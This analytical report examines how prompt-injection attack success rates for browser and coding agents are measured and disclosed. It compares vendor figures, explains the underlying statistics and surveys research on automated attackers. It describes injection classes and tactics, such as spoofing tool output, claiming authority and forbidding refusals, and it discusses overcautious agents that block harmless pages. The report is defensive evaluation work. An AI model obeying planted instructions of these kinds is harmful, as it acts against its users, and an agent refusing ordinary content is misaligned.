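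The same comparison can be made for Opus 5, a newer model. No attack on the old test succeeded against it, even without probes or classifiers, but 3.8% succeeded on the new one. Anthropic then retired the old test, and it deserves credit for this because it could have kept reporting zero successful attacks. Outsiders can see how much the earlier figures left out only because Anthropic made the test harder and reran an old configuration.

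### Later models on the new test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, again uses 129 environments. This time Anthropic ran the models inside Claude Cowork, another of its products that can control a browser, and chose environments in which the model always encountered the attack. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attack attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, with at least one success in 11 of the 129 environments. With safeguards, no attacks succeeded in any environment.

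The July safeguards were different from those in May. The July column uses "auto mode," which combines the probes with a classifier that checks each action and blocks dangerous ones. For Opus 4.8, the unprotected figure remained 31.5%, but the protected figure fell from 0.5% to 0.08%, and the number of broken environments fell from five to one. These drops came from the stronger safeguards, not from any improvement in the model. With thinking off, the protected result rose from no successes to one, a difference too small to mean anything.

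The figure of "less than 0.08%" on Anthropic's help page for Claude in Chrome probably comes from the 0.08% result. Ten attempts in each of 129 environments make 1,290, and one success in 1,290 is 0.078%. But Anthropic describes the test on that page as combining known effective techniques, which is how it described Best-of-N in November. If the figure does come from the newer test, that description makes the attacks sound weaker than they were.

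Auto mode also makes the raw quality of the model harder to see. In July it reduced every model to zero or one broken environment, but the models underneath were very different:

- Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in 0.93% of attempts without safeguards, the best result in the table.
- Mythos 5, a more capable model, failed in 29.7% of attempts and 71 of the 129 environments. Its predecessor, Mythos Preview, had failed in 5.9% of attempts in May.

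An attacker who got past auto mode would therefore meet strong resistance from Sonnet 5 but weak resistance from Mythos 5, even though both models have a protected score of zero. These results show that more capable models are not always more resistant to prompt injection.

Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat the probes and the action classifier independently, since the probes screen incoming content and the classifier screens outgoing actions. The table can't confirm this because it only gives results with both or with neither. Claude Cowork runs the probes even with auto mode off, but the table has no column for that setup. It also omits how often auto mode blocks harmless actions, which users would need to know to weigh the protection against the disruption.

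Press coverage focused mostly on the finding that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 environments. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called this a big deal, particularly since OpenAI had conceded that the problem may never be fully solved. The improvement over Opus 4.8 is large, and no other vendor has published anything like it. But the true success rate could still be small rather than zero, and the red-teamers had developed their attacks against a model two releases older. Showing that the problem is solved would require evidence about attacks written for Opus 5.

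At general release in August, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 0.3% against Fable 5 with probes and the action classifier on. It found no successful attacks against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and rated them all low severity.

### When an older model answers

The Fable 5 result looks odd because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, offers an explanation. Fable has extra classifiers to prevent misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When one is triggered, the system can pass the request to an older model to answer instead. For cybersecurity, that model is Opus 4.8.

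Anthropic included these fallbacks in its browser test for the first time. Without prompt-injection safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts (2.64%) on Fable 5.1 succeeded. Sessions fell back to Opus 4.8 in 11% of attempts, and 20 of the 29 successes were against Opus 4.8. About one in six attempts succeeded when Opus 4.8 took over, compared with fewer than one in a hundred when Fable 5.1 answered throughout. The only attack that got through auto mode in September also followed a fallback to Opus 4.8, in a session with Fable 5.

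A safeguard against one danger had therefore made another worse. Buyers can also learn less from the name of the model in a product than it appears, since an attack needs to succeed only against whichever model is answering. Testing with fallbacks on was the right decision, because a test of Fable 5.1 alone would have produced a lower number that didn't describe what users get.

With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1. However, the September test used 110 environments rather than 129, and its results are hard to reconcile with July's. Opus 5's failure rate fell from 3.70% without safeguards to 2.09%, though the model was the same. Mythos 5 failed 29.7% of attempts in July, while Fable 5, which shares its underlying model, failed 6.04% in September. Fallback to Opus 4.8 is unlikely to explain that drop, because Opus 4.8 had failed about as often as Mythos 5. Anthropic does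 not explain these differences or why the number of environments changed. It also stopped calling the browser test "adaptive" and now states explicitly that the attacks came from testing Opus 4.7.

Three more models have followed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, also from September, describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports, but cautions that it is more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), written for customers, says more simply that the model is more resistant than Opus 5. In October, Pogorelec (2026) reported progress in Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheap and fast model, in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*. Fable 5.2 came out in November. Its system card again has a section on prompt injection, which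 Mowshowitz (2026) lists among the parts he reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### What the other vendors disclose

OpenAI has published much more about how it attacks its agents than about how often the attacks succeed. Its December 2025 account of Atlas contains no success rate. In July 2026, when it announced GPT-Red, OpenAI reported that its latest model scored above 97% on several indirect prompt injection benchmarks for browsing and developer tools, which it called saturated. The figure covers a model rather than a browser product, and the announcement does not give a separate result for browsing, state how many attempts attackers were allowed or describe the safeguards.

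OpenAI's results follow the same pattern as Anthropic's. GPT-5.6 scored above 97% on the older, saturated benchmarks but resisted only just over half of GPT-Red's attacks in one of the held-back tests. A reader who relied on the older benchmarks would have been falsely reassured, as would one who relied on the 1.4% figure. OpenAI has not published a rate for any of the three places where its browser agent now works.

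Google evidently has an attack success rate for Chrome, because its engineers use one to check changes to the product, but it has not published the number. Neither its 2025 results for Gemini nor its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon includes it.

Microsoft mostly describes its defenses. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists hardened standing instructions, the spotlighting technique that Google also uses, a product called Prompt Shields and an approach called FIDES. This list doesn't show how often attacks on the agent in Edge succeed, and no comparable success rate seems to be public for that agent or for Perplexity's Comet.

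The table compares the disclosures. Where a cell has two percentages, the second is with safeguards on. Anthropic's rates are per attempt, except those from August 2025, for which the company did not specify.

| Vendor and date | Surface | Source of attacks | Attempt budget | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Claude in Chrome pilot | 123 internal test cases | Not stated | Off, then on | 23.6%, 11.2% |
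| Anthropic, November 2025 | Claude in Chrome with Opus 4.5 | Automated Best-of-N attacker | 100 per environment | Off, then improved set | 8.0%, 1.4% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Browser test of Opus 4.8 | Professional red-teamers | 10 per environment | Off, then on | 31.5%, 0.5% |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Claude Cowork with Opus 5 | Professional red-teamers | 10 per environment | Off, then auto mode | 3.70%, 0% |
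| Anthropic, September 2026 | Claude Cowork with Fable 5.1 | Professional red-teamers | 10 per environment | Off, then auto mode | 2.64%, 0% |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | Atlas | Trained automated attacker | Not stated | Not stated | No rate given |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Browsing and developer-tool benchmarks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Above 97% resisted |
| Google | Auto browse in Chrome | Automated attack sites | Not stated | Not stated | No rate given |
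| Microsoft | Browse with Copilot in Edge | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No rate known |
| Perplexity | Comet | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No rate known |

The missing figures don't show whether the other products are weaker or stronger than Claude. A company that publishes a figure like 31.5% risks alarming headlines that a competitor can avoid by publishing nothing, even if the competitor's agent would do worse on the same attacks. Gray Swan's benchmark compares several companies' models directly, but its scenarios cover coding, tool use and desktop control rather than the browser products on sale. Someone choosing between Claude in Chrome and Google's auto browse can examine Anthropic's figures but currently has none from Google to compare them with.

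## What an attack success rate measures

In May 2026, one test of coding agents produced eight different attack success rates for a single model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic had Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, make 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, with thinking on and off and with safeguards on and off.

| Configuration of Opus 4.8 | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts |
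|---|---|---|
| Thinking on, no safeguards | 7.03% | 57.5% |
| Thinking on, safeguards on | 2.09% | 37.5% |
| Thinking off, no safeguards | 17.44% | 95.0% |
| Thinking off, safeguards on | 4.11% | 65.0% |

Someone could accurately quote either 2% or 95% from this table. The agents were writing code, but the same choices affect every figure for a browser agent.

In each row, both percentages come from the same 8,000 attempts. Anthropic labeled the smaller one "1 attempt," which is a little misleading. One attempt at each of the 40 scenarios could only give a multiple of 2.5%, so 7.03% must be an average over all the attempts. In July Anthropic printed the same numbers under the clearer heading "Attempts."

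### Choosing what to divide by

An attack can fail because the agent never sees it. Suppose a tester plants 100 attacks, and the agent sees 50 of them and obeys 10. The success rate is 10% of the attacks planted, or 20% of the attacks seen. Anthropic used the second method in its November 2025 browser test and again in May. That method better measures how well the agent resists an attack. The rate for all planted attacks would be closer to what users experience, but only if the test pages resembled the pages users visit.

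The rules of a contest can also change the denominator. In May Anthropic reported on a one-week bug bounty, run with Gray Swan, in which expert red-teamers competed for prizes by attacking Opus 4.8 and other models. Four of the 12 scenarios took place in a browser. The attack success rate was the share of all submitted attempts that succeeded, but each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model. A red-teamer who failed nine times and then succeeded had to stop and contributed a rate of 10%, even if the winning attack would have worked every time afterwards.

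Averages over several kinds of software also hide differences. On Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections, Anthropic reported in September that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1. That figure combines 0.0% for tool use, 0.3% for coding and 4.1% for operating a graphical desktop. Desktop control is the closest of the three to browsing, so the 4.1% is more relevant to a browser agent.

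An attack success rate also depends on the judge that decides which attacks succeeded. Counting failed attacks as successes distorts the rate most when real successes are rare. A judge that does this for 0.5% of failures will report about 6 successes in 1,290 attempts even if there were none. Missing real successes matters less at these levels. A judge that overlooks one in ten would turn 3.7% into 3.3%. Anthropic changed its judge between its November 2025 and August 2026 results, so that change alone could have moved a low rate. A program that checks for a particular outcome avoids many of these errors, but it may miss harm that its author didn't anticipate. For example, a program that checks for email to one address won't detect the agent posting the same text somewhere else.

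An attack success rate counts every success equally, whatever the denominator. If an injected instruction gets an agent to open a harmless page, that adds one to the total, the same as if it gets the agent to empty a mailbox.

### How the rate grows with the number of tries

An agent may resist an attack once and obey it the next time, so a success rate should be reported with the number of attempts allowed. On the version of Gray Swan's benchmark that Anthropic used in July, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. If a vendor publishes only one of these rates, readers have to guess the rate for other numbers of attempts.

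The attack success rate usually levels off as attempts increase. In the February result for Opus 4.6 on a graphical desktop, which VentureBeat reported, it rose from 17.8% at one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 78.6% within eight attempts and reached nearly 100% well before the 200th. Anthropic's desktop test has 14 cases, and 78.6% equals 11 of them, so all 200 attempts probably failed in the other three.

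The ranking of two models can also change with the number of attempts. In the May coding test, with thinking on and no safeguards, an average attempt was three times as likely to succeed against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 4.7 (7.03% and 2.34%). But after 200 attempts, the attacker had broken 23 of the 40 scenarios for Opus 4.8 and 24 for Opus 4.7. A buyer worried about a single malicious email would prefer Opus 4.7, while one worried about a persistent attacker would have no reason to prefer either.

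Safeguards can lower the success rate of single attempts without reducing the share of scenarios an attacker can break with repeated attempts. In September Anthropic reported results from a stronger version of Shade that Gray Swan had trained for longer. Against Opus 5 with thinking on, it succeeded in 90.93% of coding attempts without probes and 18.21% with them, but it succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios either way. With probes, the attacker usually needed several attempts instead of one. That adds little protection unless failed attempts alert the user or the vendor.

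When a test has few cases, a single case can noticeably change the success rate measured over many attempts. In the May desktop test of Opus 4.8, the share of cases in which an attack succeeded at least once in 200 attempts rose from 50.0% to 57.1% when Anthropic turned the safeguards on. The test had only 14 cases, so the rise came from one case, which went from no successes in 200 attempts to one. Anthropic rightly treats the change as noise.

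### Failures in a few weak spots

The rate per attempt and the rate per scenario are most useful together, because comparing them shows whether the failures are spread out or bunched. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, an attacker with *k* attempts breaks a scenario with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

In July's browser test, attacks on Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded in 3.70% of attempts, with 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios. If the attempts had been independent, attacks would have succeeded at least once in about 31% of the scenarios (1 − 0.963^10), or 40 of them, but they did so in 11.

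The 3.70% success rate represents about 48 successes, all in 11 scenarios, for an average of more than four each. Attempts in those scenarios succeeded roughly 43% of the time, while all 1,180 or so attempts in the other 118 scenarios failed. The overall rate may therefore not be close to the rate in any single scenario. An attacker who finds one of the weak scenarios can expect to succeed repeatedly, even if attacks elsewhere may all fail.

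In the same test, by contrast, Sonnet 5's 12 failures were spread across 9 scenarios, close to the 11 or 12 expected if attacks succeeded independently of one another. Opus 5 was broken in nearly as few scenarios, 11, but attempts against it succeeded four times as often. The gap comes from repeated successes within a scenario, since an attacker who broke a scenario on Sonnet 5 usually did so only once.

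Successful attacks were still concentrated in a few scenarios when Anthropic retested Opus 5 in September. The 23 successes fell in 7 of 110 scenarios, but would have been spread across about 21 if the attempts had been independent. Anthropic's auto mode stopped every attack on Opus 5 in both months, so these weaknesses are in the model without that protection. Engineers can still use them to decide what to fix, since fixing a handful of situations could remove most of the failures.

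Without the count of scenarios, an attack success rate doesn't show how the successes were distributed across environments. Anthropic's 1.4% for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 corresponds to about 31 to 45 successes. They could all have come from one environment or, if they were independent and equally likely in each environment, from about three-quarters of the environments.

### What zero successes can rule out

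With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios, but a small risk often produces no failures in a small sample. Readers can use statistics to calculate how large the risk could be before zero failures would be surprising.

1. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker with 10 attempts breaks a scenario of this kind.
2. The chance that one scenario survives is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent scenarios all survive is (1 − *p*)^*n*.
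3. Choose a level of surprise. The convention is 5%, so set (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.
4. Solving for *p* gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If attackers break none of 129 test scenarios, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%. This means that if attackers could break more than 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of this size would record no successes less than one time in twenty. The real rate may be far lower. For a test of *n* scenarios with no successes, the bound is approximately 3 divided by *n*.

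The bound depends heavily on the size of the test. In September, no attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 scenarios, so its bound is 2.7%, slightly higher than July's even though both tables list 0%. Zero successes in 14 cases would give a bound of 19%.

Putting all 1,290 attempts into the formula would give too low a bound (0.23%), because the ten attempts in a scenario share a web page, a user task and a harmful goal. If the agent reliably ignores one planted comment, watching it do so ten times does not provide ten separate pieces of evidence about other comments. In the extreme case, where all ten attempts always had the same outcome, the last nine would add no evidence.

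Opus 5's result without protections gives some idea of how much repeated attempts at the same scenario add. After a standard correction for clustering, the 1,290 attempts are equivalent to at most about 300 independent ones, or fewer than two and a half per scenario. Nobody can make the same estimate with auto mode on, because no attack succeeded. Counting the 129 scenarios instead of the attempts is therefore the cautious choice. Even 129 may overstate the number of independent tests, since professional red-teamers have favorite techniques and may have used the same one on many pages.

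A more serious limit is that the formula treats the scenarios as a random sample from a larger collection, and the bound applies only to that collection. Here the collection is the attacks that professional red-teamers would write against Opus 4.7 and that Anthropic would then select. It doesn't include attacks that someone writes for Opus 5 next month. Adding scenarios would tighten the bound but wouldn't extend it to those attacks. For example, Opus 5 had a clean result on the browser test that Anthropic retired, but even a tight bound from that result would have applied to the wrong attacks.

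### From one encounter to a thousand

Anthropic reported a 0.3% attack success rate for Fable 5 with safeguards. This small risk can add up, because an agent that works every day may encounter more than one attack. If each attack had an independent 0.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success over *m* attacks would be 1 − 0.997^*m*. That is 26% after 100 attacks, just over 50% after 231, and about 95% after 1,000.

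An encounter here means meeting an attack, so a user whose agent reads 1,000 ordinary pages may never have one. Anthropic's test plants an attack in every run, so it can't show how often users encounter one. Converting the rate into a yearly risk would require knowing how common attacks are on the pages and in the mailboxes that people give their agents.

Real encounters also aren't independent. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. At an attack success rate of 0.3%, an average of three agents would obey it. If each agent's outcome were independent, the chance that at least one person was harmed would be 95%. But if all the agents run the same model, an email that fools one will probably fool many. In the extreme case, the email would have a 0.3% chance of fooling every agent and a 99.7% chance of fooling none. The attack success rate would still be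 0.3%, but the chance that anyone was harmed would fall to 0.3%, and any harm would reach all thousand people.

Real attacks also don't come from the test collection, which can make the risk higher or lower. Many will be cruder than a professional red-teamer's. In July Anthropic called its tests deliberately permissive because the attacker could optimize against the test scenarios and make many attempts, whereas real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection each time they try. A vendor may also block an attack after its first few victims, so the later encounters in the calculation never happen.

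Real attackers, however, don't pick attacks at random. Someone who has found a weak spot like the 11 in the July test will use it on every target, so the relevant rate is the 43% inside the weak spot, not the 3.70% average. In September Anthropic narrowed its claim about permissive testing to the coding and desktop tests. Nobody had adapted the browser attacks to the newer models, whereas a criminal can adapt attacks to today's product. The 95% is a good reason not to treat 0.3% as zero, but it shouldn't be read as a forecast.

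### Agents that look safe because they fail or refuse

An agent can score well without resisting attacks, most simply by browsing so badly that it never reaches them. Suppose a tester plants 100 attacks for each of two agents. A capable agent reaches 90 of them and obeys 9, while a clumsy one gets lost so often that it reaches only 30 and obeys 6. The clumsy agent looks safer as a share of all the attacks planted (6% versus 9%), but it is twice as vulnerable to the attacks it sees (20% versus 10%).

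When Anthropic ran Opus 4.5, an older model, on the newer test, fewer attacks reached it than reached the newer models because of how it behaved. The attacks that did reach it still had the highest success rate.

Counting only the attacks the agent saw doesn't entirely remove the problem. A weak agent may accept a planted instruction to collect private files and then fail to find them. A program that checks whether the files left the machine will record a failed attack, even though the agent tried to follow the instruction. As agents get better at ordinary tasks, they also get better at carrying out an attacker's instructions, so a model's attack success rate could rise without the model becoming easier to fool. Capability can't fully explain the differences among Anthropic's models, because Mythos Preview was more capable overall than Opus 4.8, yet attacks succeeded against it far less often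 in the May browser test.

An agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks, ideally measured in the same environments without the attacks, helps show whether a low attack success rate reflects resistance or incompetence. An agent that obeys 1% of attacks and completes 95% of its ordinary tasks is resisting the attacks. If it completed only 30%, it might be failing at the attacker's goals because it often fails at tasks in general.

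An overly cautious agent can also have a low attack success rate. An agent that stopped whenever a page contained anything resembling an instruction would defeat nearly every injection, but it would also stop at recipes, checkout pages and emails from the user's manager. Detectors and action checks can be too cautious even when the model behaves sensibly. To check for this, readers need the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless pages or actions that the system flags or blocks. Even a small false-alarm rate matters because harmless content is so common. A 1% rate on 10,000 harmless pages means 100 unnecessary warnings or interruptions, and a user who gets that many may start approving everything.

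A low completion rate alone can't show whether an agent is incapable or overcautious, since both leave tasks unfinished. If the agent also raises few false alarms, it is probably incapable, while many false alarms suggest overcaution. A published rate that counted only runs in which the agent both resisted the attack and finished the user's task would be hard to inflate through either incapability or overcaution. OpenAI used this standard in training against GPT-Red.

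Vendors trade successful attacks against false alarms. With safeguards and thinking on, Shade succeeded in 2.09% of coding attempts against Opus 4.8, up from 0.43% against Opus 4.7. Anthropic acknowledged the slight regression but thought the newer model balanced robustness and false alarms better, because it less often mistook harmless content for an injection. That may well have been a good decision, but Anthropic published no false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how much false alarms fell.

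Sonnet 5 had the lowest unprotected attack success rate in the July browser test, but some of its resistance might be general caution. In a separate test of coding requests that are sensitive but permitted, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 helped 91.55% of the time and Opus 5 99.82%. In September, after some changes to the test, Sonnet 5 helped 96.9% of the time. These results are only a hint of general caution, because the requests came from the user and not from a web page. The browser results for Sonnet 5 also lack a completion rate or false-alarm rate that could settle the question.

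## Attacks the campaign did not contain

A test measures resistance only to the attacks in it, as Anthropic's retest of Claude Opus 4.5 showed, so the result can mislead even if the tester counts every attempt correctly. Coverage is the share of known kinds of attack that a test includes. Low coverage tends to make an agent look safer than it is, and repeating the same attacks doesn't correct the error.

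### The weakest class sets the limit

An attacker needs only one method that works. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, turn this into an inequality. Sort all attacks into classes, and let *R*(*c*) be the share of scenarios that an agent survives when the best possible attacker may use only class *c*. Let *C* be the set of all classes and *S* the classes in a particular test. Then

min over *c* in *S* of *R*(*c*) ≥ min over *c* in *C* of *R*(*c*).

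The lowest survival rate measured in a test can be higher than the agent's true lowest rate, because the test may leave out some classes of attack. Adding a class can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. Suppose an agent survives 95% of scenarios against one class of attack, 90% against a second and 60% against a third. A test of the first two gives a worst case of 90%, and including the third lowers it to 60%.

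Even the right side can overstate resistance, because different classes of attack may succeed in different scenarios. If one class succeeds in scenarios 1 to 4 out of ten and another in scenarios 5 to 8, the agent resists either class alone in 60% of scenarios. An attacker who can use both succeeds in eight, so the agent resists in only 20%.

An attack success rate is an average, so it can also hide a weakness that the test does cover. If one class of attack makes up 2% of a test and always succeeds, it adds only two percentage points to the overall rate.

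Damianakis and Psounis give an example from Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon report, which evidently covers injections into tool-using agents as well as the jailbreaks described earlier. In 60% of scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts. That fell to 36% when the attacker could use only turn injection, which disguises the planted text as part of the conversation's structure.

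The general attacker was free to choose any technique and could have done equally well by using turn injection, but it presumably made too few attempts with it. A test can therefore allow a kind of attack but hardly try it, so the 60% was only an upper limit on the model's robustness. The scenarios involved tool use, so neither figure describes Google's agent in Chrome.

### Six classes of injection

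Measuring coverage requires a list of the kinds of attack. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) provides one, called PIAtlas. Damianakis and Psounis start from an attacker with a fixed request, such as getting an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address, and identify six other things in the planted text that the attacker can change to make the model comply. Each defines a class, and the classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. AutoPI, the attack tool they built on this list, uses 132 because they added an entry for a technique that had no sub-techniques.

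They also collected attacks from twenty public datasets and had a language model label 8,663 of them by class. The last two columns of the table compare attacks from thirteen benchmarks with attacks from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people tried to get past the defenses of a simulated email assistant. An attack can belong to several classes.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Example | Techniques (sub-techniques) | Share of benchmark attacks | Share of competition attacks |
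|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Canceling the user's earlier request | 7 (26) | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Formatting the text like a tool's output | 5 (14) | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How readable the text is | Encoding or translating the request | 8 (29) | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claiming to be the user's manager | 7 (32) | 29% | 67% |
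| Scenario framing | The situation | Presenting the task as a simulation | 4 (13) | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Forbidding a refusal | 3 (18) | 8% | 12% |

The benchmarks contain little obfuscation, though people facing a live defense used it in more than two-thirds of their attacks. AgentDojo, the benchmark researchers use most, has no attacks in the last two classes, so a perfect score on it would leave a third of the classes untested. The last column shows what people tried more than what worked, because only about 2% of the competition's distinct submissions achieved their goal.

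Damianakis and Psounis call the six classes a heuristic and say they would add a seventh if an attack required it. They checked 1,488 categories from 44 earlier classification schemes and found none that required a seventh class. But 709 of those categories fell outside PIAtlas because they describe something else, such as the attacker's goal or how the text reaches the model.

That second omission matters for browser agents. In 2025 Anthropic tested injected text in page addresses, tab titles and invisible form fields. PIAtlas treats these as delivery methods and doesn't count them as separate techniques, so a tester could try all 132 sub-techniques in product reviews without trying a tab title. Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 publicly disclosed attacks and found that many of them relied on a trick in how the attack was delivered.

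Campaigns also leave out combinations of techniques. The median benchmark attack combines three techniques, and there are 5,984 ways to choose three from 34. Most of these are probably useless, but nobody will test them all. Full coverage of PIAtlas would be a good minimum standard for the wording of attacks, but it wouldn't mean that a tester had tried everything.

### Breaking often and breaking in many ways

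For each scenario, AutoPI has a language model write one injection for every sub-technique. A second model call diagnoses why an injection failed, and the first uses the diagnosis to rewrite it. Damianakis and Psounis ran AutoPI on AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, and compared two strategies with up to 529 attempts per scenario:

- One strategy started with AgentDojo's own standard attack and kept rewriting it. It broke 67.0% of scenarios, and its successful attacks used 20 of the 34 techniques.
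- The other tried the standard attack once, went through all 132 sub-techniques and then rewrote each failure up to three times. It broke 42.9% of scenarios, and its successful attacks used 31 techniques.

The first attacker was better at finding scenarios to break, but 99% of its successes kept a technique from the original attack. The other attacker showed that the model was also vulnerable to encoded text, foreign languages and fictional framing. A report that gave only the success rates would leave out these weaknesses and make the first attacker look better in every respect.

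Attackers from other research groups show the same pattern. Climbing the Hill, which uses reinforcement learning, succeeded in 84.1% of scenarios when each attacker had the same amount of compute. More than 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority.

The comparison favors AutoPI in one way, because AutoPI generates its attacks from the same list used to measure their variety. To reduce this bias, Damianakis and Psounis had a model label every attack without telling it which attacker wrote it. They also compared equal numbers of successes, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique. With 98 successes each, AutoPI's sweep used 22.9 techniques on average and the best rival used 20.4, a much smaller gap than the raw counts suggest.

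Wide coverage also added few broken scenarios. The rewriting strategy broke 68.2% of the 949 scenarios when it had 601 attempts, and adding the sweep's results raised the total to only 70.6%, or about 23 more scenarios. On a weak target like this one, a narrow attacker can find nearly all the scenarios that break, but its results give engineers a poor list of what to fix.

Defenses can also lower an attack success rate without removing many weaknesses. Damianakis and Psounis cite *ASPIRE* (2026), a study of another attack tool that tested three defenses. A detector called PI-Guard lowered the rate the most but eliminated only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, and none of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

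### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

The usual way of training an attacker encourages repetition. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. The attacker writes a group of drafts, and each scores 1 if it hijacks the agent and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes drafts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

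Suppose seven of eight drafts use a familiar trick and six of those seven succeed, while the eighth tries something new and fails. The average reward is 0.75, so training makes the familiar trick more likely and the new one less likely. Even if the new trick had worked, it would have earned the same reward as another success with the old one, so the attacker earns no extra reward for finding a second weakness while the first still works.

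Developers have tried to fix this by adding a bonus for variety. RL-Hammer's bonus compares the text of the attacks, and its developers found that the attacker could earn it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PISmith rewards less predictable wording but cuts the bonus once the attacks start working, which is when training most favors repeating one trick.

OpenAI found that early versions of GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of attacks when they faced a single defender, and that changing the defender can help keep attacks varied. Wallace and colleagues also tried training only the attacker, so the defender never learned to resist. These attackers were more likely to repeat themselves and did worse against models they hadn't trained on.

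*Chasing Moving Targets* (2025), a study of jailbreaks, found that attackers produced attacks that were 21.8% more diverse when the defender trained alongside them than when it stayed fixed. It measured diversity with sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers. He et al. distrust such measures because details like email addresses and account numbers can dominate them. Some of the 21.8% increase could therefore reflect new subjects rather than new attack methods.

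### More attacks, weaker training

Vendors train their models on the attacks that their red-teaming finds, so red-teaming that keeps repeating similar attacks can also weaken the next defense. He et al. tested this by running two attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

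The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither collection contained. One method used prewritten attacks that imitate the markers separating turns in a chat. The other two revised each attack over about 250 attempts. The researchers repeated the experiment with another small model, Llama-8B, and with both reinforcement learning and supervised training, in which the model copies recorded examples of good behavior.

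The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, in which the most successful of the three methods hijacked the model. The last column shows the results for PIPETTE, the researchers' own attacker.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
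| Llama-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker model in three of the four settings, but two of those differences amounted to only one or two tasks. Against Llama-8B, PISmith collected only 112 more attacks than RL-Hammer, so the Llama results provide little evidence about the effect of collection size.

The case against the larger collection depends mostly on the first row, 19 hijacked tasks against 11. If the tasks are independent, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in ten between equally vulnerable models. The test was also deliberately hard. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the researchers picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. So 19 out of 40 does not estimate how often attacks succeed on ordinary tasks.

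The results for PIPETTE are stronger evidence that variety matters. PIPETTE sorts its successful attacks by strategy and gives the attacker an extra reward for each new success:

extra reward = success × (1 − *E*).

Success is 1 or 0, and *E* measures how fully the known strategies explain the attack. A working attack gets nearly the full bonus if its strategy is new (*E* near 0) and almost none if it is a reworded copy (*E* near 1).

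Against Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE collected 8,299 attacks, only 16% more than PISmith. The model trained on them by reinforcement learning was successfully attacked in 8 tasks instead of 19, and PIPETTE's attacks gave the best result in all four settings. PIPETTE's collections were also the largest, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of size. But size alone can't easily explain why PISmith's collection did worse than RL-Hammer's smaller one, while PIPETTE's, the largest, did best.

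Damianakis and Psounis report a similar result in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). After they added attacks that clustered around two templates to a model's training, the success rate of a kind of attack the model had not seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

These experiments used small models, so the size of the effect may differ for a commercial browser agent. Buyers still have good reason to ask a vendor that claims to have trained on thousands of attacks how many distinct techniques those attacks used.

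### The same models on web pages and in code

Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, found a large gap between two kinds of software. Saban, of Patronus AI and the University of California, Berkeley, built eight websites, including a bank, a shop and an email service. He wrote attacks by hand from descriptions in earlier papers and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

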